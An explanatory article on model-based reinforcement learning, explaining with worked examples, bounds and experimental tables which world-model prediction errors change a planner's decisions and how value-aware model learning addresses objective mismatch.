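# Which model errors change decisions: value-aware model learning and the errors an agent can ignore

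## How an agent plans with a learned model

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns from experience how its environment responds to its actions and uses that knowledge to decide what to do. The agent's world model, or model, is a learned approximation of how states change and what rewards follow when the agent acts. A planner uses the model to choose actions. Outside toy problems, the model is always somewhat wrong. Some of its prediction errors (the differences between what it predicts and what happens) severely harm the agent's performance, while others do no harm. For a given planner and task, an error is decision-relevant if it changes which action the planner picks, and decision-irrelevant otherwise. Value-aware model learning is a family of methods for training models so that the remaining errors are mostly ones the agent can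 ignore.

### States, actions and values

A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate the basic terms. Its *state* is the part of its situation that affects what happens next, here whether its battery is high, low or flat. Each hour it has two *actions*, to clean or to sit on its dock. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to each step: 1 for an hour of cleaning, 0 for an hour on the dock, and −4 for an hour spent flat until someone carries the robot to its charger. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. Cleaning on a high battery is equally likely to leave it high or low, and cleaning on a low battery is equally likely to leave it low or flat. An hour on the dock or a rescue always leaves the battery high.

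A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "clean when high, dock when low". The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward one hour away counts 90% as much as the same reward now. The *value function* V gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. Under the policy above, the value is about 6.9 with a high battery, 6.2 with a low one and 2.2 with a flat one. The *action value* Q is the same expected total if the agent takes a given action now and follows the policy afterwards. On a low battery, docking has an action value of 6.2 and cleaning has one of 4.8, so the vacuum should dock.

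The Bellman operator ties these quantities together. It takes any guess V about what the states are worth and produces a new guess by looking one step ahead:

$$(T^{\pi}V)(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here s is the current state, a is an action, and s′ is a possible next state; π(a|s) is the probability that the policy π picks a in s; r(s,a) is the expected immediate reward; P(s′|s,a) is the transition probability; and γ is the discount factor. The inner sum averages the guess V over the possible next states. If V is the true value function of π, the expression in brackets is the action value Q(s,a), and the operator returns V unchanged. Otherwise, each application multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, so repeated application converges to the true values.

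To find the best policy instead of evaluating a fixed one, the planner replaces the average over actions with the maximum. Repeating this update is called *value iteration*. If all values start at zero, the first pass gives cleaning on a low battery a value of 1 and docking a value of 0, because the penalty for a flat battery comes one step later. The second pass reverses the order, with 0.9 for docking and −0.35 for cleaning.

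A learning agent has only estimates of r and P, and it plans as if they were correct. The model enters the calculation only through the predicted reward and the average of V over the predicted next states. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that designers often write the reward function themselves and leave only the transitions to learn, in which case only the second term depends on a learned model.

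### Three ways to use a model

An agent can use a learned model to generate extra experience. In Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton published in 1990, the agent takes a real step, updates its table of action values from the outcome, and records the outcome in its model. It then makes K more updates of the same kind, using transitions drawn from the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes Sutton's maze experiment, in which the agent came close to its best performance after about three episodes with K = 50 and about twenty-five with K = 0.

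Rawat also tested agents in a maze where the only gap in a wall moved after 1,000 steps, without warning. The agent with 50 imagined updates per step reached the goal 42 times before the change but only about 10 times in the next 2,000 steps, because its model still described the old maze until exploratory moves revealed the new gap. A model can be useful even if it is badly out of date for a while, since this agent averaged 52 goals over thirty runs, compared with 3.5 for the agent with no model.

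The Dreamer line of agents, which descends from Dyna, trains policies on imagined trajectories in a *latent* space. This space is a compressed internal description of the situation that a neural network computes from camera images or other raw observations.

Tree search uses the model at the moment of decision. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) use nearly the simplest version in *Not All Errors Matter*. Their agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. The planner predicts the result of each of the four moves from the current square, then of each of the four moves that could follow, and so on to a fixed depth. At depth four that makes 256 sequences. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus a value for the final state, executes the first move of the best one, observes where the agent actually lands, and searches again from there. Exhaustive search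 soon becomes impractical as the depth or the number of moves grows. MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari, instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the more promising branches.

When actions are continuous, like the torque on a robot's joint, a planner can't list every option, so it usually uses model-predictive control. It samples many candidate action sequences, runs each through the model, and keeps the best. TD-MPC2, a recent example that Rawat describes, keeps a bell curve for each of the next few actions, samples sequences from those curves, and scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus a learned action value at the end. It then shifts the curves towards the best-scoring sequences and repeats. When the curves settle, the agent executes one action and plans again from the next observation. Other planners score candidates by closeness to a goal.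 *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) covers models that predict the latent state at the end of each sequence, which the planner compares with the goal's latent state.

Model error affects these uses in somewhat different ways. In Dyna, an error changes the stored action values, and the change lasts until later updates overwrite it. Tree search and model-predictive control use their predictions to rank candidates and then discard the predictions. Because they replan at every step, their predictions about the fifth step, for example, only need to be accurate enough to choose the right first action.

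### Training a model to predict

The standard way to obtain a model is to fit it to recorded transitions without regard to what the agent will use it for. With a handful of states this is just counting. If the vacuum has cleaned on a low battery 40 times and ended up flat 22 times, the model's probability for that outcome is 0.55. Counting is the simplest case of *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. With images or joint angles a table is out of the question, and a neural network with parameters θ takes its place. Training looks for the θ that maximises

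$$\sum_{i}\log \hat P_\theta(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)$$

over the recorded transitions, where the hat marks a learned estimate. If the network outputs a single predicted next state instead of a distribution, training minimises the squared distance between the predicted and the actual state, which comes to the same thing as maximum likelihood under bell-curve noise of constant width. Latent models generally minimise the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the network computes from the real next observation.

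The recipe turns model learning into ordinary supervised learning, so every technique from that field applies. It requires no knowledge of the task, data from one task can be used for another, and a perfect model would work for every task. Luo and colleagues stress the related advantage that a model can be used to evaluate policies the agent has never tried, whereas a value function is specific to the policy that produced it.

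The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, bounds how far a model's errors can throw off its estimate of a policy's value. Suppose the model has the rewards right and, for every state and action, its next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε, summing the absolute differences. Then the value of any policy, computed in the model, is within γεR/(2(1−γ)²) of its true value, where R is the largest possible reward. As ε approaches zero, so does the value error.

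The guarantee is weak unless the model's error is very small. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.01, which amounts to misplacing half a percentage point of probability, the bound is 49.5, when no policy can be worth more than 100. The lemma also requires a bound on the worst error over all states and actions, which Luo and colleagues note is hard to achieve or even to assess in practice. Real models may do better than this worst case, but the bound means we can't assume an accurate model is good enough to plan with unless it is very nearly perfect.

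An agent can seldom learn a nearly perfect model, because its data and its model's capacity are limited. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trace the practice of fitting a model first and planning with it later to system identification, the branch of control engineering that builds models of machines from measurements. That tradition assumes practically unlimited data from every part of the state space. A reinforcement learning agent is meant to learn from little data, and the data it collects is concentrated along the routes it takes towards its goal. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that in complex environments the model's error may stay above zero even with infinite data, because the network is too small or has the wrong form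 to represent the environment exactly.

So the model must be wrong somewhere, and the training loss largely determines where. Likelihood and squared error weight a mistake by how often the transition occurs in the data and by how far off the prediction is. Neither takes reward into account. If the vacuum had a camera, a model that predicts the next image could devote most of its capacity to the carpet pattern and the cat, which fill thousands of pixels, and very little to the battery light. The grid in Wang and colleagues' experiment has this problem by design. Six of the twelve numbers that describe its state, including a colour and the positions of two wandering distractors, don't affect reward, but a model trained for overall accuracy still devotes capacity to them.

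Wei and colleagues give a serious argument for prediction. From a Bayesian point of view, learning from one-step transitions is theoretically optimal, because those transitions contain all the information that the model or the policy could use. But the optimal Bayesian agent also has to account for its full uncertainty about the model in every plan, which is generally intractable. In practice, agents plan with one fitted model or a handful, so it matters a good deal which ones the loss selects.

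### Where the question came from

An early demonstration came from a water channel at MIT, where Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues (2013), in *Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes*, hinged a thin plate to a motorised cart in flowing water. The task was to keep the plate pointing upstream while the current pushed it round. Their model was the standard one for balancing a pole on a cart, with three adjustable parameters (two masses and a length) and no way to represent the fluid. They had 316 episodes of data, about 45 minutes in total, all from poor hand-made controllers. Fitting the parameters by maximum likelihood to all the data produced a controller that kept the plate up for 0.8 seconds on average, no better than the 1.7 seconds the same method had achieved with only 50 episodes.

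Joseph and colleagues then chose the model's three parameters differently. They adjusted each one up or down, planned with the resulting model, used the recorded data to estimate how much reward the plan would earn, and kept the changes that helped. The resulting controller held the plate upright for the full 10 seconds in all 10 trials. The data and the model class were the same as before, so the difference in performance came from the criterion for choosing the model. The method has to solve a planning problem for every candidate model, which is feasible for three parameters but seems impractical for millions.

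The next step was a loss function that could do a similar job at larger scale. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2016), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, suggested that fitting a full probabilistic model "might be an overkill" and proposed a loss that takes the structure of the value function into account. In the conference version four months later, *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the same three researchers made the claim without the "might be". Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, reworked the idea and restated the main concern that likelihood is an especially poor guide when the model class does not contain the true environment.

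This problem is usually called *objective mismatch*, a name Lambert and colleagues gave it in 2020. Researchers train the model to predict accurately, but they use it to plan and judge it by the reward its plans earn. In 2023, Wei and colleagues collected 46 papers that proposed remedies.

Then the meaning of "world model" widened. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term both for agents like Dreamer and MuZero and for OpenAI's video generator Sora, DeepMind's interactive environments in the Genie series, Nvidia's Cosmos and Meta's V-JEPA 2, which predicts latent states instead of pixels. As video models came under the term, it became common to grade models by how realistic their output looks. *World-in-World* (2025) put such models inside agents that had to complete tasks, and found that visual quality alone did not guarantee success and controllability mattered more.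 *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar shift in robotics towards testing whether predictions remain useful once a robot acts on them.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the newer literature tests its models and concludes that this literature has run into objective mismatch again, mostly without using the tools earlier researchers built to address it. Latent models, which don't predict pixels, have the problem too. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), an agent planning with a latent model reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of that model, the one with the worst one-step predictions was the best for planning toward the distant goals.

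## How a prediction error does or does not change the chosen action

A model with worse predictions can support better plans because a prediction error can disappear at any step between the prediction and the agent's actual return. The planner uses the predicted next-state probabilities to calculate each action's expected future value, adds the immediate reward to get an action value, and picks the action with the highest value. The agent then receives the actual return from that action.

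### Three models of one decision

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, L and R, with no discounting. Each action leads to one of three states. States x and y are worth 10, and z is worth 0. The table gives the true transition probabilities and those of three learned models. "Misplaced" is the share of the probability that a model puts on the wrong next states.

| | L: chances of x, y, z | R: chances of x, y, z | Misplaced (L, R) | Value of L, R | Choice | Reward lost |
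|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | – | 9, 8 | L | – |
| Model A | 0.05, 0.85, 0.1 | 0.75, 0.05, 0.2 | 45%, 35% | 9, 8 | L | 0 |
| Model B | 0.45, 0.37, 0.18 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 | 8%, 6% | 8.2, 8.6 | R | 1 |
| Model C | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 30%, 30% | 6, 5 | L | 0 |

Maximum likelihood strongly favours model B. With equal data on both actions, B's average log-probability for a real transition is only 0.02 below the best achievable, compared with 0.21 for C and 0.72 for A. But of the three models, only B leads the agent to choose the wrong action.

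Judging a model by its predictions, its values or the decisions it leads to can therefore give different results. Model A predicts terribly but gets both values exactly right. Model C predicts badly and puts both values 3 too low, but the agent still chooses correctly. Model B is close on the probabilities and fairly close on the values, so it has a smaller error than Model C on both, but it leads the agent to choose an action worth 1 less than the best one.

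### From probabilities to expected values

For a given state s and action a, the error in the expected value of the next state is

$$\sum_{s'}\big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,V(s')$$

where P̂ is the model's estimate of P. The differences in brackets sum to zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. If the model takes probability from one state and gives it to another of equal value, the two terms cancel. Model A does exactly this when it moves 0.45 of L's probability from x to y. If y had been worth 0, the same mistake would have cost 4.5. Model B misplaces only 0.08 of L's probability, but all of it moves from states worth 10 to a state worth 0. The resulting error of 0.8 is the largest that a mistake of that size could cause.

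If an action has 1,000 possible next states, a model needs 999 independent numbers to specify their probabilities, but the planner needs only one weighted sum of those probabilities. That leaves 998 independent directions in which the probabilities can be wrong without changing the expected value. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore argue that differences between models matter only if they change the values computed with the policies and value functions the agent will actually use.

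Wang and colleagues prove that, in their grid world, if two models agree on the six numbers that affect reward everywhere the planner searches, the agent behaves identically with either model, however badly one of them predicts the other six. The result requires that the other six numbers never influence the ones that affect reward. The designers built the grid to meet this condition, but it may be hard to establish elsewhere.

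Random sampling errors are often harmless for a similar reason. Suppose an action leads to each of 1,000 states with equal probability, and half the states are worth 10 and half are worth 0. After 100 trials, a model that estimates probabilities by counting visits gives zero probability to at least 900 of the states, so it misplaces at least 90% of the probability. But its estimate of the expected value is the average of 100 draws, which is typically off by about 0.5 from the true value of 5.

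Jamieson's *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* shows that an agent can need far fewer samples to find a near-optimal policy than to learn an accurate model, provided it can try any action in any state as often as it likes. An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million transition probabilities. The number of samples needed to learn them all accurately grows with that 10 million, while the number needed to find a near-optimal policy grows only with the 10,000 state-action pairs. The agent can achieve this by counting outcomes and planning as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. No other method can do substantially better on the hardest environments of a given size.

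This is a good argument for ordinary model learning. If the model is a table that can represent any set of probabilities, and the data cover every action in every state, maximum likelihood already produces mostly harmless errors, so a value-aware loss can improve little. The argument fails when the model is too small or has the wrong form, as with the cart in the MIT water channel, because such a model makes systematic errors that don't average out as the data grow.

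### Errors over many steps

In the three-state example the values of x, y and z were given. In a longer task the planner has to compute them with the same faulty model, so errors about later steps also enter the calculation. For a fixed policy π and known rewards, Jamieson gives the exact relation between the true action values and those computed with the model:

$$Q^{\pi}-\hat Q^{\pi}=\gamma\,(I-\gamma\hat P^{\pi})^{-1}(P-\hat P)V^{\pi}$$

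The product on the right, (P − P̂)V, is the one-step value error from before with its sign reversed, listed for every state and action. P̂^π contains the model's probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix adds up the one-step errors along the paths the agent would follow in the model, weighting an error t steps ahead by γ^t. Errors of opposite sign partly cancel in this sum.

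The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* explains that each row of that inverse, multiplied by 1 − γ, is a probability distribution that gives the discounted frequency of each state-action pair under the policy. A pair that the policy never reaches in the model has zero weight, so an error there does not affect the policy's estimated value.

To choose between policies, though, the agent also has to evaluate actions it will reject. The robot vacuum never runs flat under its best policy, but it avoids cleaning on a low battery because its model predicts a penalty of 4 for running flat. If the model put that penalty below about 0.84, cleaning would look better than docking, and the vacuum would start running flat. Raising the predicted penalty to 40 would not change its behavior. An error about a state the agent never visits therefore leaves its decision unchanged only if the planner also ignores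 that state when comparing actions, or if the error is too small, or in the wrong direction, to make a bad alternative look best.

Overestimates of rejected alternatives are therefore more dangerous than underestimates, all the more so because planners search for whatever looks good.

### From values to a choice

The planner chooses the action with the highest predicted value, so an error that shifts every action's value by the same amount does not change the choice. Model C therefore still leads to the correct action, although its errors of −3 for both L and R are far larger than model B's errors of −0.8 for L and +0.6 for R. Model B's errors lower L by 1.4 relative to R, which is more than L's true advantage of 1, so the planner chooses R instead.

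In general, write e(a) for the model's error in the value of action a, and a\* for the truly best action. The agent still picks a\* if, for every other action a,

$$e(a)-e(a^{*})<Q(a^{*})-Q(a)$$

The right-hand side is smallest for the second-best action, where it equals the action gap. The left-hand side is largest when the model overrates the alternative and underrates a\*. Even then, the choice can't change if every error is smaller than half the action gap. In the example, half the gap is 0.5, and both of B's errors exceed it. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since C's errors are six times that limit and still leave the choice correct.

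The vacuum's low-battery decision has an action gap of 1.4, so only quite a large error can change it. In the model fitted by counting, the chance that cleaning runs the battery flat is 0.55 instead of 0.5. This error lowers the value of cleaning by 0.18, which is harmless because cleaning is already the worse action. With the rest of the model correct, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.11 before the vacuum made the wrong choice, and no overestimate could make it do so.

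Some planners add their own tolerance for small errors. Wang and colleagues' planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest grid square before looking up its value. An error of less than half a square therefore has no effect, but a slightly larger one can put the predicted agent on the wrong square. As the model gets worse, performance may stay flat and then drop suddenly.

Model C's shared error does not change the choice between L and R, but it can change an earlier decision. Suppose that one step earlier the agent could either go on to the choice between L and R or stop and collect 7. Going on is worth 9, because the agent would then choose L. With model C, the agent estimates that going on is worth only 6, so it stops and gets 2 less than it could have. With model A, it goes on and chooses correctly. In a long task, almost every state is a possible outcome of some earlier decision,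 so an error that does not affect one decision can still affect the one before it.

### What a wrong choice costs

An agent that picks the second-best action in a single decision loses exactly the action gap in value, so the easiest mistakes to make are also the least harmful. A tiny prediction error can reverse the order of two actions that are nearly equal in value, but the agent then loses almost nothing. Only a large error can make it choose an action that is much worse than the best one.

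Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used this to explain something many practitioners had noticed, that agents often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. Suppose that every action value is wrong by at most ε. The agent can then make mistakes only in states where the chosen action is within 2ε of the best, and each mistake costs at most 2ε. If the share of states with an action gap below some small threshold t shrinks in proportion to t to the power ζ, the average loss is at most proportional to

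$$\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon^{\zeta}=\varepsilon^{1+\zeta}$$

Farahmand also proves a bound of this form for the total discounted loss. With ζ = 1, which roughly holds when small gaps are no more common than somewhat larger ones, halving the value error cuts the bound to a quarter. With ζ = 0, which places no restriction on how common small gaps are, halving the error only halves the bound. The bound applies to an average over states, so it doesn't rule out a serious mistake in a rare state.

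An agent can repeat a mistake over a long task, so the total loss can exceed the action gap. If the vacuum always cleaned on a low battery, the value of the low-battery state would fall from 6.2 to −0.3. That loss of 6.5 is more than four times the action gap of 1.4.

Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, give the general guarantee for such cases. If every estimated action value is within ε of its true optimal value, the agent loses at most

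$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

in total. The proof is short. In any state, the action that looks best can be at most 2ε worse than the one that is best, since the agent may overrate one by ε and underrate the other by ε. The same can happen at every later step, and a loss of 2ε per step, discounted and added up, comes to 2ε/(1 − γ).

The guarantee quickly becomes useless as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound reaches 100, the largest possible value, when ε is 0.5, only half a percent of the possible range. But no tighter bound exists in terms of ε and γ alone. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, and one action gives a reward of 2ε at every step while the other gives none. If the agent underestimates the first action's value by ε and overestimates the second's by ε, the two look equal. The agent may then choose the unrewarded action forever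 and lose 2ε/(1 − γ), which equals the bound.

Singh and Yee caution that an agent can't simply check that its error is small enough, because knowing ε requires knowing the true optimal values. They also caution that a policy can lose little discounted reward and still fail completely at the task. With γ = 0.9, a goal with a reward of 1 is worth only about 0.005 from fifty steps away, so a policy that never reaches it loses almost no discounted reward.

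### Guarantees from prediction accuracy

The results so far start from value errors, but a developer can measure prediction error most directly. Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma uses prediction error to bound value error. If ε is again the largest total error in the next-state probabilities, and the rewards are correct and lie between 0 and 1, the value error is at most γε/(2(1 − γ)²).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that the usual proof counts some of the same errors repeatedly. It allows the model to misplace a fresh ε/2 of the probability at every step, and after enough steps the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead tracked how much the real and the predicted distributions over states still overlap. At least 1 − ε/2 of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps the two distributions still share at least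 (1 − ε/2) to the power t. With correct rewards, this gives the bound

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

The improvement is large when the horizon is long or the model is poor:

| Discount factor γ | Error ε | Largest possible value | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
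| 0.99 | 0.1 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

The new bound never exceeds the largest possible value, but it is still weak. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a model could be wrong about a policy's value by a third of the range of possible values. Lobel and Parr also show that no tighter bound is possible without further information about the environment. Their example has two states, where one gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives none. In the real environment the agent stays in the rewarding state, but in the model it moves to the other with probability ε/2 at each step and never returns.

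In most environments, a model error does less damage, because one wrong transition rarely eliminates all later reward. For example, suppose the model for the vacuum with γ = 0.9 puts the chance that the battery stays high after an hour's cleaning at 0.45 instead of 0.5, so ε = 0.1. The vacuum's rewards span 5 points, so the original lemma bounds the value error at 22.5, and Lobel and Parr's version bounds it at 15.5.

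A bound that also uses the actual values of the states is much smaller. Under the vacuum's best policy, the best and worst states differ in value by only 4.7. Misplacing 0.05 of the probability can therefore cause a one-step error of at most 0.23, which becomes 2.1 after discounting and summing over all later steps. The actual error is only 0.2, because the value of a high battery is 6.7 under the model instead of 6.9, and the vacuum's choices don't change. The error is so far below the bound mostly because the model misplaces probability only between high and low battery, which have similar values.

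A bound on value errors also bounds regret. Lobel and Parr split the regret of the policy with the highest value in the model into two parts: the amount by which the model underestimates the truly best policy and the amount by which it overestimates the chosen one. Each part is at most the value-error bound, so the regret is at most twice that bound, or about 66 out of 100 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. If the model overestimates both policies or underestimates both, the two parts partly cancel, as with model C.

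The simulation lemma bounds the size of the errors but not their effect on the order of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) instead proposes an ordinal standard, under which a model is safe if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

### What an agent can leave out

The differences between predicting, valuing and deciding also appear in older research on state abstraction, which asks when an agent can treat several states as one. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, organised earlier proposals into a hierarchy of five (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are environments of the kind described here). Each level allows the agent to merge at least as many states as the one before:

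- **Same dynamics.** For every action, the merged states give the same reward and the same chances of moving to each group of merged states.
- **Same action values under every policy.**
- **Same optimal action values.** Every action has the same value in the merged states if the agent acts optimally afterwards.
- **Same best action, with the same value.** The values of the other actions may differ.
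- **Same best action.** Its value may differ.

Even the strictest level requires a model to capture less than maximum likelihood does. The agent can ignore the carpet pattern in the vacuum's camera image, since the pattern affects neither the reward nor the battery. Model A's confusion of x and y belongs in the middle of the hierarchy. If x gave its reward of 10 immediately and y gave it later, their dynamics would differ, but they could still have the same optimal action values.

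Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that when an agent plans with the merged states, the best policy it finds at the first four levels is also optimal in the original environment. At the last level, the policy may not be optimal there, even though the same action is optimal in all the states merged together.

A robot choosing between two corridors shows why. The best action in both corridors is to go forward, but one leads to a reward of 10 and the other to nothing, and entering the better corridor carries a penalty of 1. An agent that merges states with the same best action gives both corridors the same value. The better corridor then looks worse by the entry penalty, so the robot takes the other one and gets 0 instead of 9. As with model C, making the earlier choice correctly requires the values of the states that follow, not just the best actions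 in them.

Walsh and colleagues built a small grid world in which each level requires the agent to track different information. The agent moves around the grid, and it can also change a colour or advance a counter, neither of which ever helps it. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour. An agent that preserves all the optimal action values must therefore track the colour, but only to evaluate a useless action. An agent that preserves the best action and its value needs only its two coordinates. An agent that preserves only the best action can also drop one of the coordinates, but planning with the remaining one gives a suboptimal policy.

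Even at the loosest level, the merged states can represent the best policy, since the robot could follow the rule "take the better corridor, then keep going forward". Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly over policies may therefore work where value-based planning fails.

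## Experiments that compare predictive accuracy with the quality of decisions

The theory shows that an accurate model can lead to bad decisions and an inaccurate one to good decisions, but not how often this happens with trained networks. Lambert and colleagues tested this in two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure called half-cheetah run. They trained 1,000 models of the first task and 2,400 of the second. For each model, they computed the likelihood of recorded transitions under the model and the average reward that a sampling planner earned with it over ten trials.

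The relationship between a model's likelihood and the agent's reward depended on which transitions were used to measure likelihood. On recordings of expert behaviour, agents tended to earn more reward when their models had higher likelihood. The trend weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on transitions spread over the whole space. The pattern makes sense because expert recordings contain mostly the situations that a good plan passes through, so model errors there are more likely to affect the reward.

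Likelihood was also a poor guide to when training should stop. On the cart task, Lambert and colleagues ran the planner after every pass through the data. With the best networks, the planner's reward peaked and then fell, while likelihood on held-out data was still slowly improving after 500 passes.

They then searched for changes to a cart-and-pole model that would lower its reward without lowering its likelihood, altering only the last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell from 176 to an average of 98 over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. The two models produced similar plans except at one moment, when a small difference in the prediction changed the outcome.

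So a bad model can be very close to a good one, and likelihood doesn't distinguish them. But an optimiser searched for the bad model, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. The large comparison did use ordinary training, but its models differed in many ways, so it's hard to say why one led to better plans than another. Both experiments used a single planning method on simple simulated tasks.

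### Models with equal total error

Wang and colleagues' key-and-door gridworld allows a cleaner test because the experimenters control where the errors occur. They made 48 of their 55 models by adding random noise to each state predicted by the grid's true rules, setting the noise separately for the six numbers that affect reward and the six that don't. The same planner then ran 300 episodes with each of these models, searching four moves deep.

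They compared two measures of accuracy over ten predicted steps. Total error is the average squared error over all twelve numbers. Relevant error covers only the six that affect reward, weighted by how much each one changes the value of a state. A selection of the models shows how differently the two measures behave:

| Noise on relevant numbers | Noise on irrelevant numbers | Total error | Relevant error | Success |
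|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 85% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

Two of these models have total errors of 0.151 and 0.152, but one succeeds 97% of the time and the other 37%. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for relevant error, where −1 would mean that the model with the lower error always did better. Among the 48 noise models alone, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98. The squared error in the values of the predicted states also had a correlation of −0.98 with success, but computing it requires the true value function.

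The design guarantees part of this result. The planner never reads the irrelevant numbers, so noise on them can't affect its choices, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on relevant information by definition. The experiment also measures how badly total error can mislead when nobody is searching for a bad case. Because the planner rounds, noise of a tenth of a square on the relevant numbers did no harm. Larger noise did more damage the deeper the planner searched, since it built up with each imagined move.

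An error that was harmless in the original task became harmful in a second task in the same grid. The state includes a colour that stays fixed throughout an episode. The colour has no effect in the original task, but in the second it determines which of two squares is the goal and which is a trap. Wang and colleagues compared a model with heavy noise on the colour with one that had the same noise on a number that just alternates between 0 and 1. With either model, the agent succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the second task, its success rate fell to 82% with the noisy-colour model, and it entered the trap in 35 of 240 episodes. With the other model, the success rate stayed at 97%, although that model's total error was slightly higher.

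Even when prediction error is averaged over only the relevant numbers, the average can miss an error that makes the agent fail. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 12,000 random moves, which included very few key pickups. It predicted positions well. But when the agent picked up the key, the number that records whether it is carrying the key should have changed to 1, and the network predicted 0.19. The planner treats anything below 0.5 as "not carrying", so no plan it simulated could open the door. The agent moved back and forth near the wall and never reached the goal. The network's average error on that number was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on more balanced data, because the test sequences almost never included a pickup.

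### Where the gridworld results break down

The relationship between relevant error and success did not hold for the seven networks in the pool that Wang and colleagues trained from data:

| What the training loss emphasised | Transitions | Success | Total error | Relevant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key pickups and door openings | 20,000 | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
| Everything equally | 20,000 | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
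| Everything equally | 12,000 | 70% | 0.355 | 0.383 |
| Everything equally | 4,000 | 47% | 0.187 | 0.125 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 20,000 | 40% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Relevant numbers | 20,000 | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Relevant numbers only | 20,000 | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |

Both error measures had a rank correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with larger errors tended to do better, though seven networks are too few to establish this trend. Still, the network with the lowest relevant error performed worst, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use relevant error to choose between real models.

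That network's training ignored the six irrelevant numbers entirely, as the theory seems to recommend. Wang and colleagues attribute its failure to drift. The network takes its own last prediction as input at each imagined step, and its imagined states moved away from its training data. An error in an irrelevant number is provably harmless if the relevant predictions stay the same, but leaving those numbers out of training seems to have made the relevant predictions worse. Even a milder emphasis on the relevant numbers cut success from 75% to 35%. Emphasising the rare events instead gave the best result, 79%, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it beat equal weighting.

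Measuring relevant error also requires knowing which numbers are relevant. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from exploratory data by fitting a value function with a learned model and measuring how much the estimated value changed when they varied each number. The method gave about 40% of the total weight to the irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. Adding just the colour, which was irrelevant, to the correct list of six weakened the correlation among the noise models from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out half of the relevant numbers made no difference, but only because the artificial noise affected all six in the same way.

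### Latent models

An additional problem with latent models is that the network can reduce its prediction error by giving every situation nearly the same description, because it creates the descriptions in which that error is measured. Min and colleagues showed this in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* with LeWorldModel, a recent model that learns its latent space and its predictions together from images. When they removed the part of the training loss that keeps latent states spread out, prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but the model did worse on every task.

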